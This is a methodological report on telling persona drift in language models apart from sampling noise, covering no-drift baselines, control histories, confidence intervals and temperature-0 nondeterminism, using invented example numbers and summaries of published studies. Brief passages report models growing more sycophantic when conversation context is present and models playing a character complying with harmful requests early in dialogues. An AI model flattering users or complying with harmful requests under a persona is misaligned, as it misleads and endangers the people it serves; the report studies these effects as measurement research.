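# Telling persona drift from sampling noise in language models: no-drift baselines and statistical tests

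## Persona drift and the changes that only look like it

Persona drift is a systematic change, over a conversation, in how a language model presents its identity, values or character. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long programming sessions, describes a typical case in which a model that disclaims any preferences in a fresh chat may, after a long coding session, name Python as its favourite language and give a reason. Measuring drift is hard because a language model seldom answers an open question in the same words twice, even when the model and the conversation are unchanged. To show drift, a researcher has to know how much answers differ without it, and then show that the observed answers differ by more.

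A persona is the character in which a model answers. Developers can assign one through the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that a model first learns to write as many different characters by learning to continue text of every kind. Further training then makes it answer by default as one of them, the helpful Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that this training ties a model to the Assistant only loosely. In three open models, coding and how-to questions kept the replies in character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings led them away from the Assistant. They tracked this movement in the models' internal numerical activity, whereas most other studies ask models questions and examine the answers.

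### How a model draws an answer

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns these numbers into probabilities, and it then draws one token at random according to them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula for the probability of token i:

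P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model rates a statement about itself from 1 to 5, and at temperature 1 it gives probability 0.20 to "3", 0.64 to "4" and 0.16 to "5". Two draws from these probabilities disagree 52% of the time. Such differences between draws from the same probabilities are called sampling noise. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives about 0.08, 0.86 and 0.05. Two draws then disagree about a quarter of the time.

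At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer here is "4" every time. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this only hides the spread of possible answers. It can also hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. The probability of "4" could fall from 0.64 to 0.45 without changing the answer, as long as "4" remains the most probable token, while a far smaller shift between two nearly equal options would change the answer.

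Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable answers either. Chauvin and colleagues note that a model's output probabilities fluctuate between identical requests because providers process many users' requests together and spread them over different hardware. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same 120-item personality test three times at temperature 0, and it gave the same score all three times on only 87% of the items. The model is old, but the causes Chauvin and colleagues describe come from how providers serve models, so they are not specific to this one.

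### Asking the same questions through a long conversation

A probe is a fixed question used to measure a model's persona, and a checkpoint is a point in the conversation at which the researcher asks the probes or rates the replies. Ding and colleagues ask 25 probes about topics such as identity, experience and preferences at 12 checkpoints in a session of 1,242 user turns. *SPASM* (2026), which simulates people in dialogue, uses three open questions, including one about what motivates the simulated person at this stage of life. It turns each later answer, and one collected before the conversation began, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then computes the distance between them. This distance cannot be negative, and it will usually be above zero even for two answers sampled a second apart. A positive "drift" score therefore means little until researchers have measured the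 distance between two answers with no conversation in between.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two chatbots talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, and checked at every round whether the chatbot under test still followed its prompt. They reported significant drift within eight rounds in then-popular models, including LLaMA2-chat-70B, and suggested that the model gives less weight to the system prompt as the dialogue grows. Many of their prompts set a rule of style, such as answering in one sentence, so the test measured instruction-following as much as character. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, by Choi, Hong and colleagues, tested character more directly. Pairs of agents discussed 36 personal themes, and across nine models,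 the larger ones drifted more.

Ding and colleagues report that 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how Assistant-like their answers were, often by the earliest point measured. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares ways of preventing drift in simulated students with ADHD, and leaves out the low-intensity personas because earlier work had found negligible drift in them.

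Whether a persona appears to drift also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a high-intensity persona rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6 (a change of +0.20), while observer ratings of their behaviour fell by 3.50. A researcher who used only self-reports would have concluded that the persona held. Observer ratings in the default condition rose by 0.40, a change that is hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings vary when there is no drift.

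### Three different claims

Talk of drift tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

- *Two answers differ.* Reading them settles this, and on its own it shows almost nothing, as the 52% above makes plain.
- *The distribution of answers has moved.* The distribution is the whole set of possible answers with their probabilities. A single early answer and a single late one cannot show that it moved. The researcher needs repeated answers, or answers to many questions, and a statistical test.
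- *The conversation moved it.* The distribution can move for reasons that have nothing to do with what the user and the model said to each other, so this claim needs a comparison with control conversations.

Ding and colleagues compare each real session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The difference in answers shows that real content has an effect beyond that of length. But text from unrelated sessions, and the session's own text in shuffled order, shifted the answers about as much as the real session did. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to this kind of content in general, not to the history of any particular session. They use "drift" to mean a change in observable answers relative to a matched context, which doesn't imply that the model has a lasting self that has altered.

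### What can produce a difference without drift

Random sampling is the most common cause of changes that only look like persona drift, and it is present in every comparison. The other causes come from how a researcher runs the measurement or how a provider runs the model.

If the late probe paraphrases the early one, the paraphrase may cause part of the difference between their results. When Sandhan and colleagues reworded the answer options in their test, the share of items on which GPT-3.5-Turbo gave three identical scores fell from 87% to 12%. Question order can have a similar effect because the model generates each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues found that Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were sensitive to order, while the GPT models were largely robust to it.

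Many studies use a language model as a judge to rate another model's answers against a written scale. If researchers change the judge between the early and late ratings, the scores may shift even when the answers have not. In a safety test that Messing analysed, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the scores, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Wording mattered a great deal in one of these two tests and hardly at all in the other, which is a good reason to measure such effects separately for each set of probes.

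The model itself may also change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title to mean changes that materially affect a deployed system's behaviour without a matching public disclosure. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, but the company has moved it through several versions of the underlying model. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this problem, because either one reduces variation only while the version stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model endpoints (a model as one provider serves it) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them. At that rate, an update is unlikely during one afternoon's experiment but a serious possibility when months separate the baseline from the long conversations. Recording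 the dated version name helps, though Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider verify which version it is serving.

The last cause is repeated asking. When Sandhan and colleagues kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, most models answered more consistently, but their personality scores also moved away from their scores when each question was asked alone. Repeated asking can therefore create a shift that the rest of the conversation did not cause, and it may also hide a real shift if the model repeats its earlier answers. Ding and colleagues avoid both problems by copying the conversation at each checkpoint, asking the probe in the copy, and then discarding the copy.

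### The running example and its statistics

This report uses one example throughout, with invented numbers. In each of 30 conversations, a researcher asks a model 20 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, at the start and again at five later checkpoints. With one answer per question per checkpoint, that makes 3,600 answers.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Questions, each scored 1 to 5 | 20 |
| Checkpoints | the start and five later ones |
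| Conversations | 30 |
| Standard deviation of repeated answers to one question in one context | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation that a newly drawn wording adds | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of the real change between conversations | 0.2 |

The *variance* of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the scores. A standard deviation of 0.6 means that repeated answers typically land about 0.6 points from their average. The probabilities in the earlier illustration (0.20, 0.64 and 0.16) give a standard deviation of almost exactly 0.6.

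When sources of variation are independent, their variances add. If the researcher draws a new paraphrase for every answer, the standard deviation therefore grows from 0.6 to the square root of 0.6² + 0.3², or 0.67, rather than to 0.9, the sum of the two standard deviations. The same rule gives the noise in the difference between two answers to one question, asked in the same words with no change in between. Each answer has a variance of 0.36, so the difference has a variance of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.85. The score on a single question can therefore typically move by nearly a whole point on a five-point scale without any drift.

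Averaging reduces noise. The *standard error* of an average, or of any other estimate, is its standard deviation, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the whole measurement. For an average of n independent answers, it equals the standard deviation of a single answer divided by the square root of n. The mean of the 20 questions thus has a standard error of 0.6/√20, or 0.13, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of 0.19. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that language models can supply independent repeat answers, whereas people cannot forget what they said before. A model that answers all 20 questions in one conversation loses this advantage because its earlier answers influence the later ones.

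Suppose that in one conversation the 20-question mean falls from 3.90 to 3.60. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. For an estimate of this kind, it extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Here the interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.67 to a rise of 0.07, so the data are compatible with a large drop or no drop.

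The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that nothing has changed, which here means that the early and late answers come from the same probabilities. The *p-value* is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Chauvin and colleagues calculate it by pooling the early and late measurements, repeatedly splitting the pool at random, and counting how often the split produces a gap at least as large as the real one. For the fall of 0.30, the p-value is about 0.11, so about one conversation in nine would show a movement at least this large, up or down, without any drift. It is not the probability that the persona stayed the same. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, which here requires a movement of at least 0.37.

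The 0.2 in the table, by contrast, reflects real differences between conversations, since some push a model further than others. Only more conversations can average these differences out, however many questions each one contains. But adding conversations also adds comparisons, and with them more chances of a false positive. The example compares five later checkpoints with the start in each of 30 conversations, for a total of 150 comparisons. Even if the model never drifted, seven or eight of these would be expected to pass the 0.37 mark.

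## Choosing what to compare a long conversation with

All 150 comparisons in the running example set a later checkpoint against the start of the same conversation. This choice takes the least work, since the researcher already has those answers, but other choices can give very different results. A *no-drift baseline* is a set of answers collected under conditions in which the drift in question cannot have occurred. Which conditions qualify depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, answers given after a long stretch of meaningless text are a no-drift baseline for testing whether the content of a conversation changes the persona, but not for testing whether length alone does, because both sets of answers follow a long text.

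In a *fresh-context retest*, the researcher asks the probes again in a new conversation that contains only the original system prompt. A *filler control* is a conversation history with the same length and turn structure as the real one but no meaningful content. A baseline cancels a cause of change if that cause affects the baseline score and the long-conversation score equally, so that subtracting one from the other removes its effect.

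| Baseline | What it cancels | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| First answers of the same conversation | Lasting differences between conversations, such as the user or the system prompt | Everything that changed since the start: length, topic, content, the model version; also the error in the first answers |
| Fresh-context retest, run at the same time as the late probes | Changes in the model version; wording and judge, if they are the same on both sides | The effect of having any history at all |
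| Filler control | All of that, plus length and turn structure | The effect of real content of any kind |
| Unrelated or shuffled real history | All of that, plus the effect of this general kind of content | The effect of this particular history, or of its order |
| Same user messages without the persona prompt | Effects of length and topic that act with or without a persona | Loss of the assigned persona; differences between the model's own earlier replies |
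| Factual questions | Nothing, but a change here reveals a fault in the scoring or a general breakdown | Changes of style that a short factual answer cannot show |

None of these baselines cancels sampling noise. Each one adds some, because its answers are random draws too.

### The conversation's own first answers

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares each conversation with its own beginning. Four judge models rated the simulated students' ADHD symptoms after every four turns, on a scale from 0 to 54, and the rating at turn 4 served as the reference. In the 200 conversations without any corrective prompt, the mean rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by turn 28. This fall is too large to be noise, since the standard error of a mean over 200 such conversations is about half a point. But the comparison with turn 4 cannot show what caused the fall, because length, topic and the partner's replies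 all changed together between turn 4 and turn 28. It also misses any change in the first four turns.

Another weakness of using one set of answers as the reference is that any error in it affects every comparison. Suppose the model in the running example never drifts, but in one conversation its 20 starting answers happen to average 0.20 points too high. The five later checkpoints will then all appear to have dropped by about 0.20, and a chart of the conversation will show an early fall and a long plateau. The five drops will look like separate pieces of evidence for this pattern, although they all come from the same error in the starting average.

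Let S be the mean of the 20 starting answers and L₁ to L₅ the means at the five later checkpoints. Each difference Lᵢ − S has the standard error of 0.19 calculated earlier, so its variance is 0.036. Half of that variance comes from S, which all five differences share. Any two differences therefore have a correlation of 0.5, even when all the answers are independent.

This makes agreement between checkpoints much weaker evidence of drift than it looks. Without drift, S is equally likely to hold any rank among the six means. If it is the highest or lowest, all five later checkpoints lie on the same side of it. About a third of conversations without drift, or 10 of the 30, would therefore show a uniform shift. If every checkpoint had its own reference, the proportion would be one in 16.

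A significance test can go wrong in the same way. The average of the five differences has a standard error of 0.15, but a researcher who treats them as independent will calculate 0.085. The researcher will then find drift in about 26% of conversations that have none, instead of the intended 5%. Averaging over all 30 conversations shrinks the typical error in the start from 0.13 to 0.02, so false plateaus are mainly a danger in claims about single conversations. But averaging doesn't change the faulty test's false-positive rate, because it shrinks the correct and mistaken standard errors by the same factor.

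The remedy is to collect more starting answers, each in a separate copy of the opening. Asking the 20 questions five times at the start lowers the correlation between the differences from 0.5 to 0.17. If the total number of answers is fixed, the five differences are most precise when you collect √5, or about 2.2, times as many answers at the start as at each later checkpoint.

The correction rule in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* illustrates the risk of using a noisy reference. For the high-intensity persona, the software issued a correction whenever a rating differed from the turn-4 rating by at least 4.31 points, the standard deviation of the turn-4 ratings. If the whole spread were measurement noise, the noise in both ratings would give their difference a standard deviation of 6.1, and a perfectly stable persona would trigger a correction at 48% of checkpoints. The true rate is probably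 lower, because part of the spread reflects lasting differences between conversations, which the subtraction removes. In two of the three conditions that used the rule, the median conversation received four or five of a possible five corrections, and the paper acknowledges that monitoring offered little selectivity. Most of those corrections were probably justified, given how far the ratings fell, but the same rule would work poorly for a stable persona.

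The paper's main conclusion does not depend on this rule. That conclusion comes from comparing conversations that received corrections with conversations that received none. Errors in the starting ratings affect both groups, so they tend to cancel. All five kinds of correction still slowed the decline in a re-analysis that subtracted each conversation's turn-4 rating.

### When the first answer also sets the direction

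Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, took their first answers with an empty context. They asked models about moral dilemmas, safety queries and political statements, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. Some answers were ratings from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. For these, Geng and colleagues count movement away from the model's initial stance as positive:

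shift = s × (later rating − first rating), where s = +1 if the first rating is below 50 and −1 if it is above 50

This formula uses the first rating twice, in the subtraction and in the choice of sign, so it can produce a positive shift even when the model has not changed. For example, suppose a model has no settled view and its ratings scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If the first rating happens to be 58, the model counts as a supporter, and the next rating will be on average 8 points further from that stance. If the first rating is 42, the model counts as an opponent, and the next rating again moves away by 8 points on average. Over many such questions, the expected shift is 10 × √(2/π), or about 8 points. The effect nearly disappears for a model whose ratings scatter around 80, because the sign is then almost always the same.

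Geng and colleagues report average shifts after debates ranging from 13.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 29.2 for GPT-5. An artefact of 8 points would account for about 60% of the smallest shift and 27% of the largest. The artefact's actual size depends on how widely each model's ratings scatter and on how many questions the model rated near 50.

The study's questions with two options are easier to interpret. Two independent answers drawn from the same probabilities disagree at most half the time, and GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted more often than that, in 54.7% of cases after debate and 72.7% after persuasion. The shifts on the political statements were smaller, but there the web research condition can serve as a rough no-drift baseline. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers after doing web research and 13.5% after reading long texts. If random switching is equally common in both conditions, it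 cannot explain much more than the 1.7%, so the reading did change answers. For Grok 4 the figures were 10.8% and 27.2%, so noise could explain more of the change, but a sizeable effect remains.

An empty context is also a demanding comparison because everything about the later conversation differs from it. For this or a similar reason, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compares answers given without context to answers given after synthetic conversations, after real users' conversations, and with a stored user profile. Models generally agreed with the user more when context was present, though the effect varied by model. Users' demographic characteristics had no significant association with this tendency. A study with only one kind of context could not have separated the effect of having any context from the effect of that particular kind.

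### ContextEcho and its control histories

Ding and colleagues went further and compared the same coding sessions with several different references. At each checkpoint they ask a probe in a throwaway copy of the session, and again after filler. A judge model rates both answers from 0 to 3. A 3 is a fully hedged Assistant answer, such as one that begins by disclaiming personal preferences, and a 0 is a plain personal claim without any hedge. For model M at checkpoint t, the drift gap is

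Δ(t, M) = score after filler − score after the real session

A positive gap means that the model answered less like the Assistant after the real session than after filler. Because both sides use the same probe and judge, a quirk of either should largely cancel out. For example, Ding and colleagues normally introduce each probe with a request to set the coding task aside for a moment. When they dropped this request for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at one late checkpoint, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.92 after the real session and from 1.80 to 2.10 after filler, so the gap changed only from 1.14 to 1.18. However, the 1.80 is based on only five answers.

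In the broadest comparison, Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from 10 organisations on one session recorded in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They used up to 12 checkpoints per model, from agent step 100 to step 8,800, where a step is one message from either side. The main measure averages five questions about the model as a programmer, such as whether it ever tires of helping with bugs. Gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +1.00 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but Kimi was tested at only one checkpoint. Among the 22 models with all 12 checkpoints, the largest gap was +0.83.

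| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama 3.3 70B gave mostly Assistant-like answers after both real content and filler, while Claude Opus 4.1 made personal claims after both. The gap between the two conditions is almost the same for each model, so a reader who saw only the gaps would think both were stable. A gap near zero means only that real content had no effect beyond that of filler. To find out whether Opus 4.1 also makes personal claims in a fresh chat, or whether filler had already changed its answers, a researcher needs to score it with no conversation history.

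A Claude model wrote the assistant's side of the session, which also limits what the comparison between models can mean. The other companies' models were answering after a history that another model had produced. Ding and colleagues say they have not tested drift in conversations that each of the 23 models produced itself.

Their larger study used 57 sessions from 29 donors, recorded in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Claude Sonnet 5 answered the coding questions three times at each of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and again around each point where the software had condensed the history to save space. This time the references included a fresh conversation and several other histories:

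| Reference compared with the real session | Gap (0-to-3 scale) |
|---|---|
| No history | +0.684 |
| Nonsense text (lorem ipsum) | +0.200 |
| Filler | +0.165 |
| The session's own text, shuffled | +0.018, interval includes zero |
| An unrelated real session | +0.013, interval includes zero |

All three comparisons use the same kind of answers, given after real coding sessions, and differ only in the reference. Researchers would report a shift of 0.68 points if they compared those answers with a fresh-context retest, about a quarter of that if they used filler, and no shift if they used an unrelated session. None of them would have made a mistake. The comparison with no history shows that Sonnet 5 presents itself differently deep in a coding session than in a new chat. Subtracting the filler gap from the no-history gap suggests that about three quarters of this difference, or 0.52 points,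 already appears when the preceding text is meaningless, assuming that both gaps rest on comparable sets of real-session answers. Real content adds a little more, and which coding session it comes from seems to make almost no difference.

The baseline defines which drift a study measures, so a gap reported without its baseline has no clear meaning. The comparison with no history is the right one for deciding whether users will notice a change of character, since users do not care whether length or content caused it. Someone who wants to know whether a particular user talked the model into a new persona needs the comparison with the unrelated session, because the 0.68 would be badly misleading for that question.

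The choice of reference can also make studies appear to disagree. In the ADHD study *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the ratings kept falling through turn 28, whereas Dongre and colleagues had earlier found that divergence levels off. The paper points out that these results do not directly conflict. Dongre and colleagues compared a model's outputs with an external standard of goal-consistent behaviour, while the ADHD study compared each conversation with its own turn-4 profile.

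The average of 0.165 comes from one model scored by one judge, and other judges give different levels. Models also differ widely. In runs from September 2026 on newer models, the gap against filler was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

### A gap that is there from the first checkpoint

In the 57 sessions, the gap against filler was already present at the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through. It shrank slightly, by 0.041 points, between the first and last thirds of a session. In most of these runs, the model received only a fixed-size window of the session, which might by itself have kept the gap level. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the full history and found a change of +0.01 from beginning to end (95% interval −0.17 to +0.18), so a change as large as the average gap remains possible.

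A flat gap of this kind is an effect of context. A chat model of this sort carries nothing from one reply to the next except the text in its context, and it works out each answer from that text afresh. If a short stretch of real programming work is enough to make the model speak more personally, the shift appears with that stretch and lasts while similar text remains in context. A gradual change would start with a gap near zero that widened from checkpoint to checkpoint. Ding and colleagues call both patterns drift, and both involve a real difference from the baseline, but only a widening gap supports the common view that a persona slowly fades over a conversation.

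For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was +0.68 after one agent step of the representative session. Restarting the conversation every few hundred steps would do almost nothing for this model, because the shift would return as soon as it started working again. Regular restarts would have been a sensible precaution if the gap had widened slowly.

The first-answer baseline can also miss an early shift. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of +0.24 at step 1, +1.00 at step 100 and +0.80 at step 1,500. A researcher who started from step 100 would have seen no drift, or even a slight return toward the Assistant, because the reference answers had already shifted.

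When the start of the conversation is the only reference, a context effect and a noisy first answer both appear as a drop followed by a plateau. ContextEcho avoids this confusion by asking the probes after filler separately at every checkpoint, so no single error affects all the gaps. A researcher without a filler control can ask the starting questions again in new copies of the opening. If the plateau was due to an unlucky first set of answers, the gap will tend to close. The researcher can also compare the second checkpoint with the last, because a bad starting score cannot create a trend between them.

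### The same user messages without a persona

When a system prompt assigns the persona, the researcher can run the same user messages without it. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models and eight fictional characters, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as help planning a trip. The researchers cut off each dialogue's history at ten evenly spaced points, from empty to complete, and asked the model test questions at each one. The model without a persona received the same user messages but wrote its own replies, so the two histories match only on the user's side.

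As the dialogues grew longer, the models' scores on a personality test moved away from those of the assigned character and toward those of the same models without a persona, particularly when the dialogues were made up of ordinary requests. The researchers also found 41% fewer combinations of words that distinguished the two versions' answers after the full dialogues than with no history. Measuring only the distance from the character would have shown that the persona was fading. The comparison with the versions without a persona also shows that the models were returning to their default behaviour.

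In the safety results, models in character initially complied with more harmful requests than models without a persona, but refused more of them as the dialogue went on. Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat, for example, stayed in character and answered a question about causing pain when there was no conversation history, but refused it after 102 rounds. The refusal rates were converging on those of the models without a persona, which suggests that the character was fading and the default refusals were coming back. Without that comparison, the trend could suggest that long conversations make models more cautious.

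The baseline can also change over a conversation. In the dialogues of ordinary requests, answers to general instructions eventually got worse both with and without a persona, so losing the persona cannot explain the decline.

This comparison works only for a persona that a prompt assigns, since deleting a prompt does not remove the default Assistant. The model's replies also differ between the two versions, and those replies become part of the history it uses to answer later questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated all responses at temperature 0, so their curves contain no repeated answers for estimating sampling noise. But they ran every dialogue with its messages in two orders, which gives some idea of how much the order affects the result.

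### Questions whose answers should not move

A researcher can also keep the long history and change the probe. Ding and colleagues asked 22 of their models five factual questions at one late checkpoint, including the capital of France and the product of 7 and 8. The gap was exactly zero on 21 models. It was −0.20 on DeepSeek V3, which they attribute to empty output that left one of the five answers unscored.

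This result rules out the explanation that the judge marks down any answer that follows a long coding session. It is weaker evidence that the shift is confined to the persona. An answer like "Paris" leaves a model almost no room to sound personal, so the gap could be zero even if every longer answer had changed in style. Open questions on neutral subjects, such as how to choose a bicycle, would be a stricter test. The 25 identity probes are a partial substitute. Across six models that drifted, plain questions such as "Who are you?" had an average gap of 0.09, compared with 0.61 for questions about the model as a programmer. The models still identified themselves in much the same way, but they changed mostly in how freely they claimed tastes and experiences.

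Factual questions are a negative control, a condition in which the measure should detect no change. A study also needs a positive control, in which the measure should detect a change, because an insensitive measure will show stability everywhere. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used both controls while studying how stored facts about a user alter a model's reasoning on open questions. They compared each answer with one given without stored facts by measuring the distance between the sequences of values the model appealed to in its reasoning. For the negative control they put meaningless text, such as whitespace or punctuation, before the question, and for the positive control they used disclosures of major life events, such as bereavement or serious illness.

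On Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding meaningless text raised the distance by 11% compared with adding nothing, an increase that was not statistically significant. Adding life events raised it by 78%. Facts such as the user's age or occupation fell between the two, although Fang and colleagues had chosen questions to which those facts were irrelevant. The results for meaningless text and life events give readers a scale for judging the effect of the stored facts. A persona study could do the same by including a history in which the user explicitly asks the model to play a different character. If the probes detect little change after that history, a gap of zero after an ordinary conversation is weak evidence that the persona did not drift.

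Compute will usually limit how many of these baselines a study can run. In the running example, a filler control at each of the five later checkpoints would add 3,000 answers to the existing 3,600, and the model would have to process a long history for each one. A fresh-context retest takes far less compute because there is no history to process. One set of retest answers can also serve all 30 conversations if they use the same system prompt. Every comparison would then share that set's error, so the set has to be large. Asking the 20 questions 50 times each gives 1,000 short answers and brings the standard error of their mean down to 0.02.

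## Measuring how much answers vary when nothing has changed

The standard error of 0.02 for 1,000 short answers assumes that repeated answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.6. This number is given in the running example, but in a real study the researcher has to measure it for the model, questions and settings in use, by asking the same question many times while nothing changes.

Psychologists call the agreement between repeated administrations of a test its *test-retest reliability*. People may answer differently the second time because their mood has changed or they are tired. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, writes that a language model's answers can vary because of random sampling, small rounding differences in the computation, and unannounced updates by the provider.

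### Collecting the repeats

Lin's procedure is for questionnaires. Adapted to probes in the middle of a conversation, it has five steps:

1. Fix the dated model version, the system prompt, the probes and the sampling settings, with the temperature that the deployed model uses.
2. Copy the conversation at a checkpoint and ask each probe several times, each time in a new copy.
3. Ask the same probes equally often in a fresh-context retest.
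4. Do both again on other days.
5. Calculate the spread of the answers separately for each question and each context.

Lin recommends sending the questions through a programming interface (API), because chat websites often hide the model version and may add remembered facts about the user. Some software also stores replies and returns them when the same request is repeated, which makes the answers appear not to vary. Lin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not do this at the time of writing, but a researcher's own software might. Adding a unique identifier to each prompt avoids this problem, but turning off the storage is safer, since even a trivial change to a prompt can shift the answers.

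The second and third steps can give different results. A model may answer a question about its preferences almost identically in every new chat but much less predictably after a thousand turns. If the standard deviation is 0.6 at the start and 0.9 at a late checkpoint, the change in the 20-question mean has a standard error of √((0.36 + 0.81)/20), or 0.24, instead of the 0.19 calculated earlier. A researcher who measured the spread only in fresh contexts would mistake noise for drift too often.

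Repeating the measurement on other days shows whether anything besides sampling varies. Suppose the researcher asks the 20 questions five times a day. Each day's mean then has a standard error of 0.6/√100, or 0.06, so the daily means should scatter by about that much. If they scatter by 0.15, the remaining variation between days has a standard deviation of √(0.15² − 0.06²), or about 0.14. Collecting more answers on the same day will not average out this variation, but asking the early and late probes on the same day will largely cancel it.

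### How far to trust the measured spread

A spread calculated from a few answers is very uncertain. For n normally distributed answers with a measured standard deviation s and a true standard deviation σ, the quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a known distribution, the chi-square with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% confidence interval for σ as a multiple of s:

| Repeats | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval if the estimate is 0.6 |
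|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.36 to 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.41 to 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 0.46 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 0.53 to 0.70 |

If the estimate of the spread is wrong, the test for drift will be miscalibrated. For example, if the true standard deviation is 0.9 but the researcher believes it is 0.6, about 19% of conversations without drift will exceed the 0.37 threshold, instead of the intended 5%.

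Ratings from 1 to 5 do not follow a normal distribution, which matters when each question is repeated only a few times. With the probabilities from the first section (0.20 for "3", 0.64 for "4" and 0.16 for "5"), five answers all agree about 11% of the time. About two of the 20 questions would therefore appear to have no noise, and any later change on them would look like certain drift.

Pooling the questions, by averaging their 20 variances and taking the square root, solves most of this. With five repeats per question, the interval for the pooled standard deviation runs from 0.87 to 1.18 times the estimate, or from 0.52 to 0.71 if the estimate is 0.6. The pooled figure also works for the 20-question mean, because the noise in that mean depends only on the average variance of its questions. It does not support claims about a single question, which may be far noisier than the rest. The number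 of repeats a study needs depends on the size of the change it has to detect.

### Why temperature 0 does not solve the problem

Setting the temperature to 0 to reduce sampling noise can exaggerate small changes. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.51 and "3" a probability of 0.49, and after some conversation the two probabilities swap. At temperature 1, the average rating falls from 3.51 to 3.49, which is too small a change to call drift. At temperature 0, every answer changes from "4" to "3".

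Repeating the question doesn't reveal the problem. All the early answers are "4" and all the late ones are "3", so both groups have a standard deviation of zero and the change seems beyond doubt. But the repeats show only that the software makes the same choice each time, not how close the choice was.

Lin (2027) raises a related objection in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Temperature 0 gives the most consistent answers, but it may also be the setting that least resembles ordinary use. Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set it, so the study ran the model three times on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, which hid variation in the number of valid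 test cases for ten of the requirements.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, explains why identical requests can get different answers at temperature 0. The company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The replies split further after that.

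The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result every time. It therefore rejects the explanation engineers often give, that language models' replies vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

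The order of the additions changes because the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the person sending a request cannot see or control. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the model then continues from a different text.

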